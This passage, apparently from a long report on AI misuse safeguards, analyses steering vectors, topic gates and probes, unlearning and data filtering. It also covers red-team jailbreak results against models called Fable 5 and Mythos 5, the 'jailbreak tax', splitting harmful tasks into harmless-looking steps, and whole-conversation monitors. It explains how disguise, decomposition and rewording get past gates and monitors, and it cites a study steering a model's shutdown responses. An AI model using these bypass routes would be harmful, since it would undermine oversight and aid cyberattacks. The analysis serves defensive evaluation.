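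Here g(h) is the existing gate, and m₁ and m₂ are lists of zeros and ones that switch the steering of each activation off or on (⊙ means multiplying item by item). The first list keeps only activations that reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. The second keeps an activation only if its current value is more typical of that behaviour. If an activation averages 4 on toxic text and 1 on harmless text, with equal spread, the method steers it when its value is 3.8 but not when it is 1.5.

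The researchers compared methods under the same limits on lost general ability. Steering could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5%, and lower the probability of the right answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 3%. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma 3 4B's continuations were toxic. CAST cut this to 3.70%, and CAST with both filters cut it to 2.14%. The best result, 0.48%, came from adding the filters to DSAS, which varies the strength of steering instead of only turning it on or off as CAST does.

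Removing a subject was much harder. The team tried to stop the models from mentioning seven everyday concepts, such as football, clouds and balloons. Within the same limits, CAST alone left the concepts at 65% of their original level on Gemma, and the best combination of filters left them at 46%. On Qwen 3 1.7B, the best result was 59%. If steering can't stop a small model from writing about balloons without exceeding a modest limit on damage, it is unlikely to remove virology cleanly.

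### Uneven effects

An average effect can hide requests on which steering does nothing or does the opposite of what the developer intended. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both the size of the effect and the share of inputs that steering pushes in the wrong direction.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) shows that a fairly accurate gate can be paired with a suppression step that rarely works. The model had to choose between accepting a shutdown and continuing to run. A classifier detected the shutdown scenarios, and the system then applied steering to change any answer in favour of continuing. On 96 new shutdown scenarios, the classifier caught 75%, and 90% of its detections were correct. Steering changed the model's choice in only two scenarios, each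 time with only one ordering of the two options. Some of the remaining answers needed no change, and the system discarded any steering that failed its safety checks. The model is also very small. Even so, the second factor in the formula for help withheld was close to zero, although the first was fairly high.

CAST can also become less effective as models get larger. Turani and colleagues used it as a baseline for hiding facts about invented authors. On the smaller of their two sets of facts, its forgetting score fell from 0.58 on the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.24 at 3 billion and 0.08 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.01 without steering, so CAST had almost no effect at that size. Their own method scored 0.54 on the same model, although it too let some facts through, including the florist and the game developer.

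Steering can also disturb safety training unrelated to its target. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that it can interfere with trained refusals and cause more refusals of harmless prompts. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a way to restore the lost safety while keeping the intended effect. A developer who adds steering to suppress a capability would need a correction of this kind.

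### Suppressing a behaviour and suppressing a competence

Tone and refusal are choices among answers the model could already give. A model that can write a polite reply can usually write a rude one, so steering only has to make the rude one more likely. Refusal is especially convenient to steer because researchers cited by Davaripour had already found a single direction that controls it in each of 13 chat models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of many behaviours, concludes that steering is powerful for regulating mood but "an unreliable mechanism for factual or identity-based constraints".

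A competence like exploit writing is a different sort of target because it depends on skills that programmers use every day for other purposes: careful code reading, knowledge of how memory works, planning, and a lot of debugging. The activations may contain a direction that marks text as being about exploits, and steering against it may well stop the model from discussing them, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model worse at debugging.

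The same problem arises with cheese. A vector made by subtracting ordinary recipes from cheese recipes captures what is specific to cheese, such as the names, the typical phrases and perhaps some facts about rennet. Heating milk appears in both sets, so it mostly cancels out. Turani and colleagues go further and remove the part of the vector that points towards the knowledge they want to keep. This protects the custard recipes, but also the cook's ability to heat milk for paneer.

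If a developer raised the steering strength until the model failed at the whole task, including the skills it shares with other tasks, the result would be close to a poor fallback model, and the developer could have used a good one instead. Steering is worth the trouble only if it can remove the ability to do the restricted task while leaving neighbouring abilities mostly intact, and nobody has publicly shown that it can do this for competences.

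Most of the published tests don't address the question:

| Study | What steering had to change | Gated? | Does it test a competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Refusal by subject | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues, *AxBench* | Adding a concept to an answer | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues, *Improved Representation Steering* | Adding or avoiding a concept | No | No |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Toxicity, mentions of a concept | Yes | No |
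| Herbster and colleagues | Honesty, compassion | Partly, token by token | No |
| Davaripour | Choice to accept a shutdown | Yes | No |
| Turani and colleagues | Memorised facts and texts, cyber knowledge | Yes | In part |

*SteeringSafety* (2025) measures the side effects of steering, including with a CAST-style gate, but like most of this research, it steers refusal, hallucination and bias rather than capabilities.

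The partial exception is a test on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help in a cyberattack. Turani and colleagues' gated steering lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 43.10% to 26.47%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU, an unlearning method that retrains the weights, did slightly worse on both tests, at 28.20% and 57.50%.

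This is an impressive result for a method that involves no training, but this kind of test suits steering best, because each question states its subject openly and the model only has to pick a letter. A steered model that scores near chance might still be able to find a flaw in a program and work out how to exploit it over 50 steps. The exploit-building benchmarks that Anthropic uses for its own models would be a much better test, but none of the steering studies used one.

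### Reworded, disguised and split requests

Turani and colleagues also come closest to testing gated steering against users who want to get round it. Their gate works outside the steered model. A small text encoder turns the request into a vector, and the gate compares that vector with the centres of several clusters of forbidden material. If the similarity to any cluster reaches 0.55, the system picks the matching steering vectors and rotates the hidden state away from them. Rotation keeps the hidden state's length the same and does less damage than plain subtraction.

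The gate fired on 86% of direct questions about the forbidden authors and 1% of unrelated questions. When the direct questions were wrapped in seven common kinds of jailbreak, it fired on 74% of them. On these wrapped questions, the overlap between the model's answers and the hidden answers was 0.37 with the gate on and 0.63 with it off, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference.

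This gate copes with new wording, at least on a 1-billion-parameter model and a set of invented authors. But the tests did not include disguised requests, since every wrapped question still contained the original question word for word and the paraphrases asked about the same authors. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a simple method that only matches words, the gate did just as well. It seems to recognise subjects at a coarse level, so it may miss a request whose wording does not identify its subject.

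No published test appears to have tried topic-gated steering against a restricted task split into harmless-looking steps, or against disguised requests.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Unlearning and data filtering don't need a gate, but unlearning is hard to do without damaging the model's other knowledge. Turani and colleagues compared their method with several unlearning techniques that edit the weights. When the task was to forget 5% of the invented authors, three of these techniques reduced the score on everything else to zero for all three Llama models. Unlearning can also be so shallow that storing the model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, brings back some of what it had supposedly forgotten.

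Filtering the training data goes deeper than steering because it changes what the model learns. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The models showed no loss of unrelated ability, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. This resistance matters most when a developer publishes the weights or fears that someone will steal them. Steering offers no protection in either case, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the vectors.

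A company that filters its training data would have to train a second model to sell the same ability to vetted customers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a method that could avoid this. During training, text on the restricted subject updates only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later delete. When used to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, the method tolerated mislabelled text better than filtering did, and restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU. A developer could in principle keep the reserved weights for approved biologists and delete them for everyone else. The public version would then need no biology gate to protect that knowledge, but it would also give students and doctors worse answers to biology questions.

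Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does not stop a user from supplying it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still reason about and use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Filtering training data may do little to remove a skill that consists mostly of ordinary skills. A model that had never read about cheese would still know that acid curdles milk and that cloth strains out solids, and a capable model could work out how to make cheese from these facts. Filtering probably works best where the danger lies in particular facts, as it sometimes does in biology. In cybersecurity, a developer could filter out accounts of known attacks, but a model that reads code well enough to fix its flaws is also good at finding them.

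## Renamed and disguised requests

A disguised request is an attempt to get past the gate through wording alone, so that the suppression step never runs.

### Why new words are a weak disguise

The simplest gate is a keyword filter. Under the cheese ban, it might block any request containing "cheese", "paneer" or "rennet". A cook can get round it by asking for the firm white blocks that go in a spinach curry. The developer can add "white blocks" to the list, but then the filter also blocks requests about white blocks of tofu, and the cook can use another phrase.

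A probe is harder to fool this way, because the model has to infer what the cook means before it can give a useful answer. The model will probably answer about tofu unless its activations carry the information that the dish is paneer, and a probe could detect that information.

In the invented model from the discussion of steering, cheese recipes have average activations of (3, 1) and other recipes (1, 1). Suppose a probe on this model computes z = 2a₁ − a₂ − 3 and converts z into a probability.

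| Request | Activations | Probability from the probe | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paneer recipe | (2.8, 0.4) | 0.90 | Blocks |
| The white blocks in a spinach curry | (2.3, 0.9) | 0.67 | Allows |
| A very roundabout description of paneer | (1.4, 1.2) | 0.20 | Allows |
| An ordinary recipe | (1, 1) | 0.12 | Allows |

The probe catches the first two requests at a threshold of 0.5 but misses the second at 0.7, so a wide safety margin helps against disguise as well as ordinary errors. The third request is difficult to catch because the developer would need a threshold below 0.20, which is close to the score of a recipe that has nothing to do with cheese.

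Tests of the real system also suggest that simple disguises work poorly. 10a Labs, a testing firm, spent about 20 hours trying established jailbreaks on a single ransomware task and failed. According to Anthropic, the firm found that the gate responded to risky keywords and also, once enough pieces had appeared, to the overall pattern of the work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an outside test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. It found that fixed ways of obscuring text almost never worked and that attacks that adapt to the model's responses accounted for most of the remaining successes.

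Neither result shows how much the probe contributed, because the gate's second stage is a language model that can recognise paraphrases, and Fable's trained refusals also stop some requests.

### Two reasons a gate can still miss

One reason the probe misses a request is that the wording is far from its training examples, as with the food chemist's question about clumping proteins. The model may answer correctly while most of its activations reflect chemistry, which the probe's fixed weights barely pick up. More training data can fix this kind of miss once someone has found it.

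The other reason is that some requests are ambiguous, and more training can't fix that. An inspector enforcing the cheese ban and a secret cheesemaker may both ask what traces cheesemaking leaves in a kitchen, one to find them and the other to clean them up. The gate can't tell the two apart, as with the drug developer's question about a toxin.

Cybersecurity has a great many questions like this. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber gate is supposed to distinguish:

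| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's gate was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing (attacking a system to check its defences) | Block for everyone |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
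| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Penetration testers do the work in the second row every day. Anthropic says their requests differ from an attacker's in context, meaning who is doing the work and who authorised it. The gate can't verify either, so Fable 5 blocks the whole category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known users. This avoids guessing at intentions within the category, but it also blocks the professionals. A disguised request from the second row can still look like a real one from the third or fourth.

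Another outside tester, ALICE, found that the gate blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, but ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks Anthropic had set.

### The launch tests that the gate passed

Anthropic based most of its launch testing on a set of realistic attack tasks, which ranged from a few tool calls to long interactions. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the cause was probably a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability in the model.

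| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with a similar gate | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | 0% compliance |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final launch gate | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then partial progress on multi-step work |
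| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with a very similar gate | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One realistic exploit task, several simpler tasks |

Anthropic ran the two bounties with Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests. Participants could write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), add tools and use other models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. By June 5, the public contest had taken on the order of 1,000 hours of effort. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more obvious legitimate uses and depended on reframing the particular question or building software around the model.

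A thousand hours over 100,000 attempts averages about 36 seconds per attempt. Many of the attempts must have been quick variations, so the total is better evidence of how well the gate resists many people making quick attempts than of how well it resists patient specialists.

The private bounty provides little evidence about whether Fable 5 was harder to break than the stand-in. One attempt in 50,000 succeeded in the public contest. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 successes on average, so zero successes was the likely result either way. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 2,000 rules out only success rates above about one in 670, at 95% confidence.

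Anthropic lists several other limits. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule kept the private contest small. The public contest used a probe trained on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, because a probe only works on the model whose activations it was trained on.

The unnamed partner reported the clearest result in the table. Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, and the partner rated the safeguards as the most robust of any model it had tested. However, Fable 5 also complied with none of the requests when the partner used no jailbreak, and trained refusal may explain part of that. The 30 jailbreaks were also public, and the gate should handle public techniques best, because Anthropic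 says it aims to keep the gate robust to all known attacks and trains on imitations of the jailbreaks that worry it most.

### The launch tests that it failed

The UK AI Security Institute quickly succeeded with single requests using a jailbreak that its own red-teamers developed through manual and automated methods, with help from cybersecurity experts. The answers covered subjects that the gate is supposed to restrict, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

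This result and the unnamed partner's can both be true if a gate can block almost all known disguises and still fail against a new one. One would expect this pattern if the main weakness is wording far from the training examples, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about the institute's method to confirm it.

In agentic work, the institute sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and was modifying its attack in a way it thought might succeed. It also warned against using the time it took to judge how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

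Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, got further on one task by finding a strategy that led Opus 4.8, behind a gate very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The company had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't carry over to other tasks.

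Five days of work by the company's professionals is a substantial effort, and it roughly matches Anthropic's expectation that the gate would hold for several days against top experts. But five days is not much for a criminal group or a government. The damage is limited because the company had to start again for each new task.

The UK institute, AISI, has also published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to the Fable safeguards. The team got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on agentic work, but found no universal jailbreak. So the attack, which had beaten earlier gates, didn't transfer easily to this one, though five days of testing by one team doesn't rule out success with more effort.

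The institute's longer record is also mixed. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

The bounties and the expert tests measure different things, so the bounty results shouldn't outweigh the expert results just because they cover many more attempts. The bounties, whose participants worked without automation, show that casual disguise rarely works. The expert tests show that disguise can work for a few specialists who have days to try, at least for single answers and particular tasks. The institute's figure of a few hours is more relevant when someone needs only one answer. The evidence from June is more reassuring about whole attacks, because no tester reported a method that worked across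 tasks.

### Results for Fable 5.1

Outside testers had less success with disguise against Fable 5.1, but the tests were different. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It got no working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. The partial successes it reported came from splitting tasks up, sometimes using a second model as well.

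10a Labs ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts without obtaining anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan tried an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies, including some from its own contests. The attacker got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Gray Swan also gave 24 files with known vulnerabilities to Fable 5.1. The attacker never got the model to produce a working exploit, but it did get the model to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic's policy now permits.

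Anthropic's own automated attacker found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The system card's robustness section has no new result from the UK institute, which had made the fastest progress against Fable 5. All these tests predate Fable 5.2, the current version, so they are only indirect evidence about the gate now in use.

### Amazon's bypass and the argument over it

The bypass with the largest consequences came from outside the official tests. Amazon's researchers used it to obtain several vulnerabilities and one piece of exploit code, and it led to the June export controls. The controls took effect at once and barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from the two models. Anthropic shut out every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

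Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It distinguishes jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, or slightly beyond it into ambiguous requests, from narrow or universal jailbreaks that unlock something harmful. In its view, Amazon's technique reached only routine defensive work that the gate blocks as a precaution. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of the centre's opinion and not a published test.

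The government imposed export controls three days after the launch, which suggests it took the finding much more seriously. Anthropic's account doesn't give the government's reasons, but at least two arguments support treating the bypass as more than an intrusion into the margin.

Anthropic's July list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which the gate is meant to block for everybody. The same list rates finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, so most of what Amazon obtained does fall in the margin. The single piece of exploit code is harder to classify because Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether it was a demonstration of a flaw or a working exploit. In the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic treats a demonstration as acceptable and a working exploit as a failure.

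The second argument is that the same technique might have worked on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. The researchers' prompting caused the gate to miss requests that it was set to block. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to such a model, but that covers only what the researchers obtained.

Anthropic has the better argument about the harm done, since the bypass gave users almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. The gate still failed, though, and how serious that failure is depends on how broadly the technique works. Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

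Anthropic repaired the gate anyway. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. That figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a variation designed to get past it. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

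Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon's researchers were working from source code. If they were, then under the looser rules that came with Fable 5.1, simply asking gets users much of what the researchers obtained.

### What a disguise does to the answer

A request can get past the gate and still produce a poor answer. If the cook's description of paneer is too obscure, the model may give a recipe for tofu, or one that stops making sense halfway through. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

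The tax is hard to measure on dangerous questions, because checking the answers takes rare expertise and researchers seldom have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology, either by instruction or by extra training, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were right. For some tests they instead reworded school maths problems to sound sinister, so that a model's existing safety training would trigger. The tax is

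jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under a jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so the jailbreak tax measures answer quality, not how often the jailbreak works.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Under one jailbreak, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, lost up to 91% of its accuracy on school maths, falling from 93.9% of problems correct to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the damage came from the particular technique and not from the refusal training. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer was.

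Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax was about as high in the larger models. This could have somewhat reassured a developer, since it implied that disguising requests would keep making answers worse as models improved.

Later evidence from Anthropic points the other way. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text in some way. On average, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and by 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

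Most of the remaining loss came from one of the five tests, on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four was about 3.5%. With jailbreaks applied, Opus 4.6 at full effort still beat Sonnet 4.5 without them on every test.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues mostly used encodings, and found that stronger models can decode text that weaker ones can't read. Several techniques in the earlier study had another model rewrite the request, and if the rewriting loses or changes part of the question, a stronger model can't recover it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, to imitate a determined user. The Llama comparison covered only three sizes from one family of 2024 models, so the newer study is the better guide to current systems. Neither study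 included Fable or Mythos.

The jailbreaks that pass the gate matter more to a developer than the average over all 28. When Zhu and colleagues ran 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, most techniques almost never got through, but one automated technique got through 92–100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. They conclude that a safety argument shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

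Disguising a request seems to reduce performance more when the task needs reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied mainly on recall. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differ in other ways.

Disguising requests may reduce performance even more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training act as a biology research agent, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%, although one reduced them by only 1.7%. A disguise has to last for the whole task, but with the encoded jailbreaks, the agents slipped back into plain language in between a quarter and three quarters of their turns, where a real monitor could have caught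 them. Keeping up the disguise throughout might reduce scores further, or a more skilful attacker might find a way to do it with less loss.

For a user facing a fallback, the loss matters only in comparison with what the weaker model would have given them openly. If the strong model scores S, the fallback scores F and the disguise costs a fraction t, the disguised request gets a better result when

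S(1 − t) > F, or equivalently t < 1 − F/S

On CyberGym, where Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, the break-even loss is about 7%. A disguise that caused a 7.7% loss, the average for Opus 4.6, would leave the user slightly worse off than the fallback. On the Firefox test, where the scores were 8.8% and 88.4%, the break-even loss is 90%. Even a 40% loss would leave the user with working exploits in about 53% of trials, six times the fallback's rate. Zhu and colleagues measured their losses on biology tasks, so these examples are illustrations, not predictions, but they suggest that the jailbreak tax is least likely to deter users on tasks where the fallback scores furthest below Mythos 5.

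## Tasks split into steps within one conversation

A user who splits a task into steps can ask about each one in plain words, because each step also belongs to some harmless subject. Disguising the task instead requires hiding the subject of the whole task.

### Why every step can pass

Suppose one cook in 1,000 is secretly making cheese and asks four questions in turn: how to heat milk, how to sour it, how to strain it, and how much salt to add. Suppose also that a cheesemaker is six times as likely as any other cook to ask each question. The first question raises the odds of cheesemaking from 1:999 to 6:999, a probability of about 0.6%, which is too low for any usable gate to fire. A gate that scores each message separately starts from the original odds each time, so it gets 0.6% for all four questions and lets the whole recipe through.

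A gate that reads the whole conversation keeps the evidence and multiplies it. After k questions,

odds of cheesemaking = 6ᵏ / 999

| Latest question | Probability, message judged alone | Probability, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating milk | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Souring it | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Straining it | 0.6% | 17.8% |
| Adding salt | 0.6% | 56.5% |

The second gate can catch the cook, but only late in the conversation. With a threshold of 50%, it fires on the last question, when only the salt is missing. With a threshold of 15%, it fires one question earlier, but about 82% of the cooks it stops at that point are making something else. The example also overstates how well the gate works because it treats the questions as independent. Anyone making yoghurt will ask several questions about milk in a row, so evidence builds up more slowly in real conversations.

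Fable's gate probably has access to the whole conversation. The design it follows includes a classifier that reprocesses the exchange as the reply grows. Even a probe that scores one token at a time uses some of the history, because a model's activations at each token depend on earlier text. But a probe trained to detect a subject may pick up only the latest message's subject and miss a purpose that has built up over 20 messages, so this has to be tested.

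### DecompBench

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured what happens when agents get the steps of a harmful task one at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that use ordinary business software, such as a database, a code host and a file store. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, and almost half involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. Each task splits into 3 to 9 steps (6 on average), for a total of 1,522 steps.

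The researchers checked that the steps looked harmless by giving each one, without its parent task or neighbouring steps, to three guard models. These are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and the researchers had not used them to build the benchmark. On average, the three models labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the steps as harmless. One person also labelled 150 randomly chosen steps and agreed with the models on 94.7% to 98.7% of them.

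These figures give a rough idea of how a gate would perform if it judged each step alone. The strictest guard flagged about 53 of the 1,522 steps. Blocking them would interrupt only 21% of the tasks, even if each flagged step belonged to a different task.

Kothamasu and colleagues then gave seven agents each task twice, once whole and once in steps. They counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any of its steps, and as completed only if the final result passed every check.

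| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

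Splitting the tasks removed most of the refusals for every agent. The two newest closed models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused more of the split tasks than the others, but still complied with more than four in five. They also completed fewer than smaller models in the same families, which the researchers attributed to overthinking. Failures on split tasks usually came from mistakes such as malformed commands. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of failures, depending on the agent.

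The users in this test gained a real advantage over a person with only a small open model whose refusals had been removed. That model attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none.

The results are indirect evidence about topic gates, though. The researchers cleared the conversation between steps to imitate someone using several accounts, so no agent could reread earlier steps and connect them. Most of the tasks also fall outside the subjects that Fable's gates cover. The agents ran with their default safety settings, and the results don't distinguish trained refusals from any blocks by a gate.

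DecompBench is also close to a worst case, because the researchers designed its tasks to split cleanly. They also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that adapts existing tasks. The agents refused 7% to 24% of the split tasks there, compared with 2% to 6% on DecompBench. When a harmful task doesn't split cleanly, each step contains more signs of harm for a gate to detect.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

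The natural fix is a sequential monitor, a second model that rereads the conversation after each addition and scores how suspicious it has become. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful agent tasks split into human-checked steps. Their monitor reads the user's messages and tool outputs, but not the agent's replies, and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal.

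Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested that approach and several alternatives on conversations built from the same dataset. They used 582 harmful tasks of 3 to 13 steps, a second version of each with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless tasks. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The results below are for Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, as the monitor.

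| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks together | 95.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% |
| User messages and tool output so far (2025 prompts) | The chance of a harmful goal | 92.7–94.9% |

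The last row covers only five of the nine prompts from the 2025 work, because the other four gave the top score to so many harmless conversations that no threshold could meet the 10% limit.

All nine models that were tested both ways separated harmful from harmless tasks better when they read the whole conversation than when they read one message at a time. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters caught 88% of the harmful conversations when it read everything and 69% when it read single messages, which supports the earlier claim that cheap models can do this monitoring.

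Single messages revealed much more here than in DecompBench. DecompBench's guards flagged about 3% of steps, while the single-message monitor here caught 78% of conversations. One reason is that the agents in Pramod and colleagues' data often did something openly harmful well before the end, such as entering an account without permission. The monitor also had several chances to catch each task. How much a gate misses by judging each message on its own therefore depends heavily on how cleanly the task splits. A whole-conversation monitor might help most on DecompBench's cleaner splits, or those conversations might contain too little evidence of harm for it to detect. Kothamasu and colleagues left defences to later work, so their results don't show which is true.

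Varying the attack weakened the monitors only modestly. Mixing in harmless requests lowered each monitor's catch rate by 1 to 5 percentage points. In a small experiment, a language model reworded the agent's comments in 40 conversations that the whole-conversation monitor had caught. The model had up to five attempts at each conversation and received feedback from the monitor. Two of the 40 got through. The model left the user's requests unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about a user who words each step carefully. The researchers warn that their benchmark doesn't measure robustness to a deliberate attacker. The benchmark is also synthetic, since Gemma wrote all the agents' messages and invented the tools' output.

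A false-alarm rate of 10% on harmless conversations is far too high for a public product, even with a 96% catch rate. By comparison, Anthropic's weapons gate for Sonnet 4.5 would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the false-alarm limit to 2%, at least two of the three main monitors in the table had no usable threshold for split tasks, because they gave the top score to too many harmless conversations.

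Rereading also costs more as a conversation grows. If a conversation has N messages of equal length, a single-message monitor reads N messages in total. A monitor that starts from the top each time reads

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

That is (N + 1)/2 times as many, or about 36 times as many for a conversation of 72 messages. The gap is smaller in practice, partly because a monitor can skip some messages. Asking the monitor to reason at length before giving a score is less worthwhile. This used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens with Gemma for a slight gain in accuracy, and 38 to 113 times as many with Qwen 3.6, where accuracy fell. A gate like Fable's avoids much of this computation because a probe that needs little compute does the first screening.

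*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to topic gating. The rules banned all exploit exercises and allowed ordinary software work, so the monitor mainly had to recognise the subject. The monitor was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, that read everything in one agent's context. It caught essentially all attacks that stayed within a single context, including split ones, and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless sessions. On average, it caught the split attacks while the attacker was still gaining access to the target.

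Brown and colleagues also built a version that compares sessions with one another. They had six red-teamers attack it for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. It caught all 29 sessions in which the red-teamers split a task within one conversation. If those sessions were independent, that result is consistent with a true catch rate as low as about 90%.

### The 400-turn test on Fable 5

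None of those monitors guards a public frontier model. Anthropic provides the most direct evidence about a gate that does. It built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. In each run, the attacker had up to 400 turns to try to get a target model to complete one short cyber task. If the gate blocked a message, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, which let it work through the task in small pieces.

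| Target, with its normal safeguards | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% |

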